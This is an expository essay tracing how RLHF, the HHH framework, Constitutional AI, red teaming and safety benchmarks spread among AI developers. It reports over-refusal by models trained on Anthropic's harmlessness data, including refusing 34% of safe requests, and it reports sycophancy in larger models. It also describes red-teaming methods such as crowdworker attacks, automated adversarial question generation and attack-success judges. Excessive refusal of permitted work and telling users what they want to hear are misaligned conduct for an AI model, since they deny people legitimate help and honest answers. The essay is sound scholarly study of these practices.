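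The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Even a company with no interest in safety therefore had a strong reason to adopt RLHF, because adding human feedback could please its customers more than building a model a hundred times larger, and for far less money.

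At first, Ouyang and colleagues' training made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. This was an alignment tax, the performance lost or extra resources spent in making a model safer. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in, and explained that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption".

InstructGPT showed that a company could cheaply train a model to follow instructions, but it was less impressive as a demonstration of safety. It made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising, and it produced less toxic text when users asked it to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when users asked for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and they named the model's tendency to follow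 harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

### Anthropic's assistant

Three months before the InstructGPT paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had proposed a broader aim. In this paper, an early one from Anthropic, they called an AI system aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, or HHH:

- **Helpful**: it makes a clear attempt to do what the user asks, as concisely as possible, and asks questions when it needs more information.
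- **Honest**: it gives accurate information, expresses the right degree of uncertainty, and does not mislead people about its own abilities.
- **Harmless**: it is not offensive or discriminatory, and it politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" described an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless (HHH), partly because these words were "simple and memorable" and therefore easy for other people to use. The paper acknowledged that the three aims are vague and can conflict, as when a user wants help hurting someone. Other safety researchers had offered more careful definitions of alignment, but those were harder to test. Anyone could type a request into an assistant and judge for themselves whether the response met the HHH criteria.

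The researchers started with about the simplest method available. A language model tends to continue a text in the style in which it began, so two of the researchers, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, wrote a 4,600-word opening text, or prompt, containing 14 invented conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They did not try to optimise it. The team then tested the prompt on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using about 200 pairs of answers in which each model had to favour the better one.

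The prompt helped, especially with larger models. In its 14 conversations the assistant never refused a harmful request, but the prompt still made large models better at recognising harmless answers. The test had weaknesses. The models scored best on honesty even though they made things up in conversation, which the researchers found ironic.

A prompt of 4,600 words takes up much of the text that a model can handle at once, and the computer must process it every time. Askell and colleagues got round this with *context distillation*, which trains a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original behaves with it. In symbols, the copy's parameters *θ* minimise

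*L*(*θ*) = *D*(*p*₀(*X*|*C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*))

where *C* is the prompt, *X* is other text, *p*₀ is the original model's probability distribution, *p*_θ is the copy's, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Simply training on the prompt would have a different effect. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 in a prompt expects 64 next. A model trained on those numbers learns that such lists are common, but has no reason to begin its next text with 64. People who compared the two versions preferred the model with the prompt to its distilled copy only about 53% of the time, so the shortcut lost little.

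The researchers also measured the "alignment tax", the ability a model loses when it is made to behave well. In two tests of writing computer programs, the prompt made small models worse, apparently by confusing them, but made the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters somewhat better. In a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size lost a little accuracy, though changes in how the researchers formatted the test made a much bigger difference. The alignment tax on large models was therefore small or absent. This evidence is limited because a polite prompt is a very mild intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger ones might reduce performance more. The result fitted Anthropic's argument that safety researchers needed large models, since anyone who had studied only small ones would have concluded that making models safer made them noticeably less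 capable.

Askell and colleagues planned to learn something whether or not the project succeeded. If they and others kept failing, they wrote, they could identify the hardest problems, and such faltering progress would be "a persuasive argument" for spending more on alignment and for "more cautious norms around scaling up and deploying models". The project succeeded, so they never used that argument. They also worried that people might use progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness. Showing that safety costs companies little gives them a reason to work on it, but also weakens the case for slowing down.

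### Harmlessness and the public dataset

The following April, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the prompt with RLHF. Hired workers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, to show the researchers what to train against. The researchers retrained the models about once a week and had the workers chat with the new versions, which kept improving the data.

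RLHF is a much stronger intervention than a prompt, but its effect on ability depended on model size in the same way. Models with fewer than about ten billion parameters did worse on standard tests after the training. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion, did as well as before when the test included worked examples, and better when it did not. Training for good behaviour also improved models that Anthropic had already specialised in programming. The researchers called such gains "alignment bonuses" and concluded that there was little reason to release a model without alignment training.

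Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained mostly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. The researchers thought their data caused part of the problem, because workers always picked the worse reply, which taught the model what to avoid but not how to handle a harmful request well, as a hostage negotiator might.

At the end of the paper, they wrote that they hoped to have given "compelling evidence" that developers can make a system both safer and more useful without making it perform worse. They released their helpfulness comparisons at once, promised the harmlessness data for later, and hoped that publishing such data would become standard practice. They complained that recent work by others suggested it was not. They argued that AI as a whole could become less safe if companies guarded alignment data as a commercial advantage. They suggested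 that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise might one day create such datasets, so that private companies would not decide alone how AI should behave.

### Who took it up

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI soon used Anthropic's term HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) in the InstructGPT paper and credited Anthropic for it. Amanda Askell, who had developed the HHH definition, co-authored both companies' papers, having worked on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI. The shared term is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had persuaded a competitor.

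DeepMind followed in September 2022 with an assistant called Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained it with RLHF and said that they had borrowed HHH from Anthropic. They replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly, which suggests that they had thought about the framework before using it. The method itself came to DeepMind with Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, who had previously led the OpenAI team that applied human feedback to language models. Jan Leike had moved the other way, from DeepMind, where he worked on the 2017 experiments, to OpenAI, where he led the alignment team.

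OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after training it in much the same way as InstructGPT. Any company that wanted a similar product then had an obvious reason to copy the method, whatever it thought about safety. Critics say that RLHF sped up AI development by making AI more useful, while Christiano thinks somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later.

Meta is the clearest example of a competitor using Anthropic's work. *Llama 2*, the paper on the chat models Meta released in July 2023, lists 122,387 helpfulness and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic among the training data. Meta had about 1.4 million comparisons of its own, more than eight times as many, so it could have managed without Anthropic's. But it used all of Anthropic's harmlessness data for its safety training. It also trained separate preference models for helpfulness and safety because Anthropic had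 measured a conflict between the two.

University researchers made even more use of the data. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 1,000 citations of the paper that introduced the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it. Of the 100 prominent citing papers they read, fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to test new ways of optimising a model for human preferences, or cited the work as background. Anthropic's dataset met researchers' need for a large public set of comparisons. *RLTHF*, a paper on using less human feedback, still used it in February 2025, with 161,000 training examples, alongside OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, with 93,000.

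Some of this research further reduced the resources the method needs. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several techniques that do not need a separate preference model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model directly from people's choices. This helps developers whether they want a better product or a safer one.

The dataset was also worse than its popularity suggests. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had marked as the less harmful of a pair. Only 12% were refusals or explanations of why the request was harmful. In 44%, the model had failed, for instance by writing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. Another 44% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

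Models trained on such data learned to refuse too much. After training on the helpfulness data alone, GPT-2, an old language model, refused almost nothing. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe requests, but also 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans, against 20% of those that mentioned older people. Chehbouni and colleagues deliberately chose old, small models with no safety training of their own, so the experiment shows the effect of the data, but newer assistants won't show the same figures. Anthropic had warned in its paper that always picking the worse reply was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, but few who used the data seem to have taken this in.

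Half of the 100 papers mentioned a loss of usefulness from making models safer, described as a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness or as an alignment tax. Chehbouni and colleagues thought this loss came largely from crude objectives and poor data, and that the dataset's popularity had made it look inevitable. Anthropic had set out to show that large models could be made safe with almost no such loss, but its data helped spread the opposite impression.

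The methods that improved products spread furthest. Helpfulness training improved them directly, and the InstructGPT paper's case for it rests on customers' requests. Basic harmlessness also has commercial value, because a company can't sell a customer-service assistant that insults people. Refusing to help build a bomb is a safety measure, but it also protects the company's reputation, so Meta's use of the harmlessness data doesn't reveal its motives.

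The parts of Anthropic's proposal with little commercial value were less widely adopted. Meta used the public comparisons but kept its own private. The chipmaker Nvidia published a small, high-quality set of 10,000 pairs, but these concern helpfulness. *HelpSteer2* (2024) explains how the company collected them, "to inspire similar collection efforts". No independent organisation took over deciding what assistants should learn.

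### From comparisons to written rules

Publishing the comparisons also did little to show outsiders what a company was training its models to do, because nobody can read tens of thousands of choices and work out the overall pattern in them. Several groups therefore began to write down the behaviour they wanted.

DeepMind gave Sparrow 23 rules, including not to make threats, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. Glaese and colleagues showed workers one rule at a time and asked them to trick the assistant into breaking it. The workers succeeded in 8% of conversations. With a specific rule, the researchers could see which kind of failure they were fixing, whereas Anthropic had let its workers decide what counted as harm. Google had already collected judgements on individual rules for an earlier assistant, LaMDA, and OpenAI had printed its instructions to InstructGPT's contractors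 in an appendix.

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues went further and had a model apply the rules to itself. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles and started with an assistant trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify what was harmful in its reply and rewrite it. The new reply advises against the plan because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers repeated this process with many requests and randomly chosen principles, then trained the model on the rewritten replies.

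Next, the researchers had a model compare pairs of replies and pick the one that better fitted a principle. They used these choices instead of human judgements about harm to train the preference model, but people still judged helpfulness. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

Workers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than Anthropic's earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections, whereas the earlier assistants had tended to dodge awkward questions. The researchers had told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the test favoured the quality they were trying to produce. But it is reasonable to want an assistant to be less evasive, and the older training had rewarded evasion.

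Bai and colleagues wanted to save labour and prepare for systems whose work people would struggle to check. They also wanted to make a political point about transparency, and chose the word "constitutional" partly to emphasise that developers of a general AI system cannot avoid choosing principles to govern it, "even if they remain hidden or implicit". They admitted that they had picked their own principles in a fairly improvised way, and thought a wider group should rewrite them. They also recognised that leaving judgements to a machine could make decisions harder to inspect.

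Using a model's judgements in place of people's is cheaper, which appeals to developers who spend a lot on labelling. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), models trained on AI feedback also do better on some reasoning tasks and make up fewer facts. The paper adds that OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a process for models that reason at length before they answer, appears to use this kind of feedback.

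Publishing the rules has less immediate value to a company, although it can help customers know what they are buying. OpenAI published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a much longer document that mainly gives reasons for behaving in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Such documents let outsiders check whether models behave as the company says it wants, which they could not do with private comparison data.

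It is hard to tell how far OpenAI was following Anthropic, because it had been writing instructions for its contractors since before *Constitutional AI* appeared, and the public was by then asking why chatbots answered as they did. The influence on researchers elsewhere is clearer, because they adopted the word "constitution" when they could have called their rules something else. *C3AI* (2025) proposes a way to choose principles for a constitution and test whether a model trained on them follows each one. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) applied the idea to robots and compared 339 constitutions, some written by people and others by language models. On a test where guessing would be right half the time, a model with no rules did little better than that, while one with a 32-line constitution agreed with the desired answers 82% of the time.

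Anthropic also helped test its suggestion that more people should have a say. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public proposed principles and voted on them, and a model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's standard principles. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers the project, found clear evidence that major AI companies had explored such methods, but concluded that none seemed to have been "meaningfully adopted". Unlike RLHF or a published list of rules, public input would require a company to give up some control over its product.

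## Red teaming as a shared practice

Anthropic collected its harmlessness data by paying people to red team its models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave in order to find and fix their faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) explained how the company had organised the work, including the workers' instructions and pay, and released the resulting 38,961 attacks. They hoped this openness would help researchers agree on "shared norms, practices, and technical standards" for red teaming language models.

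If two laboratories each report that one attack in ten succeeded, nobody can tell whose model is safer unless the attackers had similar skills and time and the laboratories counted successes in the same way. If one laboratory publishes its procedure, the other can copy it, which saves money and makes their results comparable. Researchers who dislike the procedure can object to a particular step and propose a better one. Once enough laboratories follow it, others will expect a laboratory that skips a step to explain why.

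It is difficult for a company to be the first to share its red-teaming data. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that they had spent at least $60,000 on workers alone, and that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Publishing the data also gives journalists a collection of the product's worst outputs. The researchers listed bad publicity among the reasons against releasing the data. Their first reason in favour was that it seemed good to "double down on a norm" of sharing what red teams learn.

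### Attacking four kinds of model

The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants did the task that produced Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, choosing the more harmful of two replies at each turn. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and in four types. The plain model was given only one sample conversation, to make it answer like an assistant. The prompted model was given the 14 helpful, honest and harmless conversations from Anthropic's earlier work. The third type used rejection sampling, in which the prompted model generated 16 replies and a preference model picked the two least harmful. The fourth was trained with RLHF. The researchers assigned workers to models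 at random and did not tell them which one they were attacking.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made no clear difference for the other three types. Rejection sampling gave the most protection overall, though often because the model gave evasive answers.

The prompt gave no measurable protection against people who were trying to beat it, which contradicted the team's earlier finding that it made large models less toxic. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the earlier test had been too easy because it used a fixed list of prompts that were less hostile than a person in conversation. This result is probably the paper's best argument for red teaming, since the safeguard had looked effective on a standard test.

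The result for RLHF is weaker than it first appears. Ganguli and colleagues measured harm by the workers' ratings of their own success and by a preference model's scores. RLHF models improved with size on the preference model's scores, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend. Some improvement in the scores was to be expected even if people would not have noticed any, because RLHF had trained the models to get high scores from a preference model built on the same comparisons. The two measures did tend to agree across the whole dataset, which is some reassurance.

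About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Some of them saved time by reusing a template and changing a word or two, because Mechanical Turk paid them by the task. The researchers repeated their analysis controlling for each worker's skill, and the main results held. This supports the comparison between models, but it doesn't make up for attacks that nobody tried. The models were trained on code as well as ordinary text, yet no worker asked for a malicious program. Anthropic's staff, experimenting informally, found kinds of failure that do not appear in the data.

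It was also hard to say when an attack had worked. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and judged whether the attacker had succeeded. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P* is how often two judges agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. With the original attacker included as a fourth judge, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, 0.49 means that two judges agreed on about three quarters of the conversations. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same procedure on the same model and still report noticeably different results.

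Ganguli and colleagues presented many of these problems as reasons for cooperation. They proposed bringing together people from several disciplines to decide who should do red teaming, how to protect those people, what to tell them, how to analyse the results and what counts as success. To protect their own reviewers, they interviewed people who manage content moderators, then gave the reviewers warnings, previews that let them skip a conversation, and hourly pay. In 49 survey responses, 15 reviewers rated how upset they felt at an average of 0.31 out of 4.

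They also wanted a neutral forum for deciding what to publish. They had consulted academics and representatives of three other companies about releasing the attacks, but felt they had made the decision "in a vacuum". Anyone could use the data to train a more harmful model, and that June an independent researcher had released a chatbot trained on offensive posts from 4chan. They expected the problem to get worse, because red teams testing more capable systems would find things more dangerous to share.

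### Earlier red teams

Red teaming is much older than language models. In the 1960s, the US military used the term for people who played the Soviet Union in exercises. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for teams that imitate attackers to find weaknesses in an organisation's systems.

In April 2020, more than two years before Anthropic's paper, Brundage, Avin and colleagues recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that AI developers run red teaming exercises and share their best practices and tools. They suggested forming a community of AI red teamers from different organisations, who could examine cases and publish guidance together. They also warned that if everyone tested in the same way, everyone might miss the same faults. Jack Clark, one of the many co-authors and later a co-founder of Anthropic, also helped write the proposals in the 2022 paper, so those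 proposals partly continued this earlier work.

Paying people to provoke a chatbot also had a precedent. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, collected 5,784 conversations in which workers tried to get unsafe replies out of several chatbots. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers trained a filter on the results. They called their method Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. The organisers of a research challenge on judging chatbots still gave the dataset to participants in 2025 (*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, 2025).

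DeepMind used the same data to automate the work. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (February 2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write half a million questions and put them to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier trained on Facebook's conversations flagged more than 18,000 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. When the researchers trained the questioning model to provoke such replies, the rate rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the same word. The researchers therefore saw their method as a complement to human testers. Ethan Perez later co-authored Anthropic's paper.

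That same February, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for faults in DALL-E 2, its image generator, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI chose them for their expertise, whereas Anthropic knew little about its workers' expertise.

Ganguli and colleagues cited all this work and gave Facebook's release as a precedent for their own. Red teaming AI, using paid workers and publishing the results had all been done before. But their dataset was nearly seven times as large as Facebook's, and they tested much bigger models, including some trained with RLHF. They also explained their doubts and choices at unusual length.

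### From GPT-4 to government policy

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about when Anthropic's paper appeared, so it is very unlikely to have got the idea from that paper. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, cites Ganguli and colleagues only as one example of how others had used red teaming. It takes its definition of red teaming from Brundage and colleagues.

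The exercise was more like the one for DALL-E 2. More than 50 specialists in subjects such as chemistry, law, education and cybersecurity tested early versions of GPT-4. Ganguli and colleagues had admitted that they couldn't tell whether their workers were able to judge answers about weapons or drugs. OpenAI's testers included a professor of chemical engineering, who told the Financial Times in *OpenAI's red team* (2023) that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. The company acknowledged that choosing experts also introduces bias, since they tend to look for risks that universities and AI companies already worry about.

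Governments took up the term that summer. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the American National Standards Institute reported in *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment* (2023). The White House's list of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), begins with red teaming. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test major new models for dangers ranging from biological weapons to discrimination. They also promised to disclose their procedures and to set up or join a forum to develop shared standards.

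Anthropic's researchers had asked for something similar a year earlier, as had Brundage and colleagues in 2020. But the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, and they let the companies decide how many testers to use, how long to give them and what to do about the faults they found.

The following month, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls the largest AI red teaming exercise ever. According to the paper, when ChatGPT came out nine months earlier, few people in AI had heard of red teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity.

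In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red teaming eight times. The officials who drafted it had evidently used the 2020 definition by Brundage and colleagues, directly or through a document that repeated it, such as OpenAI's. Brundage and colleagues had described "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated red teams that take on an attacker's mindset and methods. The order described "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", most often by dedicated red teams that "adopt adversarial methods". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the large developers were routinely describing their red teaming when they released new models.

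Red teaming would very probably have spread without Anthropic's paper. OpenAI and DeepMind had already started, security specialists already had a name for it, and ChatGPT gave companies and governments a reason to hurry. The paper more likely contributed by making its data public and showing other researchers how many decisions red teaming involves.

### One word, several methods

By the time of the executive order, people working on AI had come to expect red teaming. In one survey on good practice at companies trying to build human-level AI, 98% of respondents agreed that these companies should commission outside red teams before releasing powerful models. They may not all have had the same activity in mind. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, complained of a "lack of clarity" about what AI red teaming was.

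*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the fullest criticism of the practice, examined 104 research papers and six exercises, including those on GPT-4 and two versions of Claude and one held at DEF CON. Some organisers had a specific danger in mind, such as threats to national security, while others asked testers to find anything harmful. Experts worked on GPT-4 for months, but crowdworkers and conference visitors had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to go for whatever was easiest to provoke.

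Companies had also not followed Anthropic's example in publishing. The organisers of only three of the six exercises released any examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and only Ganguli and colleagues released a full set of attacks. When Anthropic tested Claude 2 for risks to national security in 2023, it withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive, but it was trying out a way to share them privately with the people who needed to know. This was reasonable, and Ganguli and colleagues had more or less predicted it. But it means that publishing everything can't create a standard for the most dangerous risks.

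Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI verged on "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They noted that testers had found problems in all six cases, but no developer had decided against releasing the model. A company's own staff may be reluctant to recommend against a release, and outsiders have no power to stop one.

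The absence of a cancelled release is weak evidence on its own. Ganguli and colleagues were doing research and had no product launch to stop, and a developer who repairs a fault before releasing the model has used the test well. The stronger complaint is that outsiders often could not find out whether anyone had repaired anything. Feffer and colleagues had to rely on what companies disclosed, so they may have missed unannounced repairs. They also found that in every case red teaming had turned up harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They wanted to keep the practice and give it more structure, and wrote a list of questions for organisers, such as what would count as success and who would be responsible for fixing the faults.

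As early as the GPT-4 card, OpenAI said in a footnote that it was looking for clearer terms than "red teaming" to avoid giving "false assurances", but it kept the term for simplicity. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, addressed to the US standards agency, used a new definition that covered tests by the company's staff, outsiders and other AI models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) described how the company worked with outside testers, but noted that methods, goals and results still varied across industry, universities and the public sector. It did not recommend a single procedure, since testing at each stage has limits. Testing an early version without safeguards can warn developers of a model's basic risks, but may not show everything the model can do. Testing the released product shows what users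 encounter, but only after they have begun to use it.

Microsoft's testers go further and attack whole products, including the ordinary software around the model. After testing more than 100 products, they called red teaming a "central practice" in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), but acknowledged healthy scepticism about how well current efforts worked. Computer security specialists have tested whole systems like this for decades. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), AI red teams have mostly developed separately from them, with their own tools and conferences. The paper recommends joining the two.

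Academic researchers commonly report red teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found this measure in 66 of the 76 red teaming papers they reviewed. But only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the decision to software.

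To see how much this mattered, Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges from the papers the same 1,040 replies, from two of Meta's older models under the same attack. The judges all agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them harmless. The 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 replies that a human reader had counted as successful attacks. Some judges counted almost anything short of a refusal as a success, while others looked for text that did what the attacker had asked. By one judge's count, the newer model was more than twice as vulnerable as the older one, with a success rate of 7.7% against 3.5%. By another's, the older model was more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%, though that gap could be due to chance. The human reader saw little difference between the models.

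Only one person did the human reading, and both models were small and several years old. Large differences also held up whichever judge was used, since all eight rated a second method of attack far more effective than the first. The experiment is mainly a warning about small differences, which companies and researchers often use to claim that one model is safer than another.

These papers most often reused AdvBench, a list of 520 test requests that other researchers published in 2023, rather than Anthropic's attacks. Wan and colleagues recommended that researchers define harm, describe the judge and its settings, and check its decisions against a sample that people have labelled. Ganguli and colleagues had reported most of this for their own experiment in 2022, but they had left the definition of harm to the workers.

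## Published evaluations and the safety policies built on them

A red team's results depend on who attacks the model and who judges the answers. The designers of an evaluation, or benchmark, decide more in advance by writing a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. They release both so that other people can run the same test on other models.

A published test can influence even developers who do not want to follow anyone's example. It turns a vague quality such as honesty into a number, which gives engineers something to improve. Outsiders can use the test to compare several companies' models and publish a ranking. Once most developers report a score, customers and journalists may ask why another developer does not.

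### Tests of truthfulness

Language models learn by imitating text that people wrote, including text that is wrong. To measure how much this matters, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a superstition or misconception. They tested their first drafts on GPT-3 and dropped the ones it always answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them first. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer, and the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

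The best model's answers were true 58% of the time, against 94% for a single human participant who could use the internet and had about two minutes per question. Within a family of models, the largest usually did worst, presumably because a model that is better at imitating text also picks up more misconceptions from it. Lin and colleagues suggested that changing how developers train models would improve truthfulness more than making the models bigger. This gave safety researchers a useful argument at a time when larger models did better on most other tests.

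The researchers also trained a version of GPT-3 to mark the answers. Its marks matched those of human markers 90 to 96% of the time, so anyone could get a score quickly. The paper's appendix soon included results for Anthropic's first assistant, DeepMind's Gopher, and OpenAI's WebGPT and InstructGPT. Hilton worked at OpenAI, so OpenAI was partly adopting an employee's test, but Anthropic and DeepMind had no author on the paper.

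The scoring rule counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get full marks. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured informativeness. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic described how to have language models write test questions, since writing hundreds by hand is slow. They produced more than 150 tests this way, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. They found that larger models were more inclined to sycophancy, a tendency to repeat a user's opinions back to the user. Such tests take so little effort to produce that researchers can cover almost any trait they can describe. But many of the tests ask a model what it would do or prefer, and the answer may be a poor guide to what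 it does when given a task.

### When a safety score measures ability

If developers treat a safety score as a target, it matters whether they can raise it without making anything safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for many popular safety tests in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety.

They began with 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the scores of 26 chat models into a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. After putting the columns on a common scale, they looked for the single weighted combination of tests, *PC*₁, that best separated the models. This is the first principal component, a standard way of boiling many related measurements down to one. Each model *i* then got an overall ability score:

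*ability*ᵢ = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by ability and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if they match exactly and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model.

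| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
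| Human jailbreaks | resists tricks that people have written | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | does not simply agree with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

TruthfulQA scores correlated with models' general ability about as strongly as scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate with each other (81.5%). In 2021, the test had seemed to show that scale made models less truthful, but by 2024 a company could expect a better score just from building a stronger model.

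Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined had this problem. Sometimes the fault lies in how researchers calculate the score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If *C* is the model's confidence and *P* is how often it is right at that level of confidence, the average breaks into two parts:

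*Brier score* = average of (*P* − *C*)² + average of *P*(1 − *P*)

Only part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the calibration part had a 20.1% correlation.

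These results are a problem for anyone hoping that a published test will become a norm. If every company reports TruthfulQA, nearly every new model will seem safer than the last, and companies will meet the norm without doing any safety work. Test designers can't easily prevent this. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions whose answers are stated in the text, for comparison with the ambiguous questions that reveal prejudice. Scores on the easier questions had a 76.8% correlation with general ability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety, according to Ren and colleagues. They also described an image-recognition test whose designers had proposed a score that adjusted for general ability, but later users gradually stopped using that score.

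They recommended that designers report each new test's correlation with ability and prefer tests where it is low, but warned that a low correlation does not make a test good. The negative correlations are perhaps more useful, because they point to problems that get worse as models improve, where safety researchers can contribute the most.

The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. It also compares whole models, so it can't show that a particular training method failed to make a particular model more truthful. Ren and colleagues went further than their evidence when they called theorising about alignment "a counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research. They showed that the available tests of alignment mostly measured ability, which is a reason to want better tests but little evidence about whether the underlying worry is correct. One of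 the researchers, Dan Hendrycks, had helped to create ETHICS, so they were willing to criticise their own work.

### Testing other companies' models

Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, tests models in simulated situations rather than with a fixed list of questions. A researcher describes a situation, and an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any actions the tested model takes. A third model scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy, co-operation with harmful requests and other faults. Anthropic tested 14 leading models in the first trial, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

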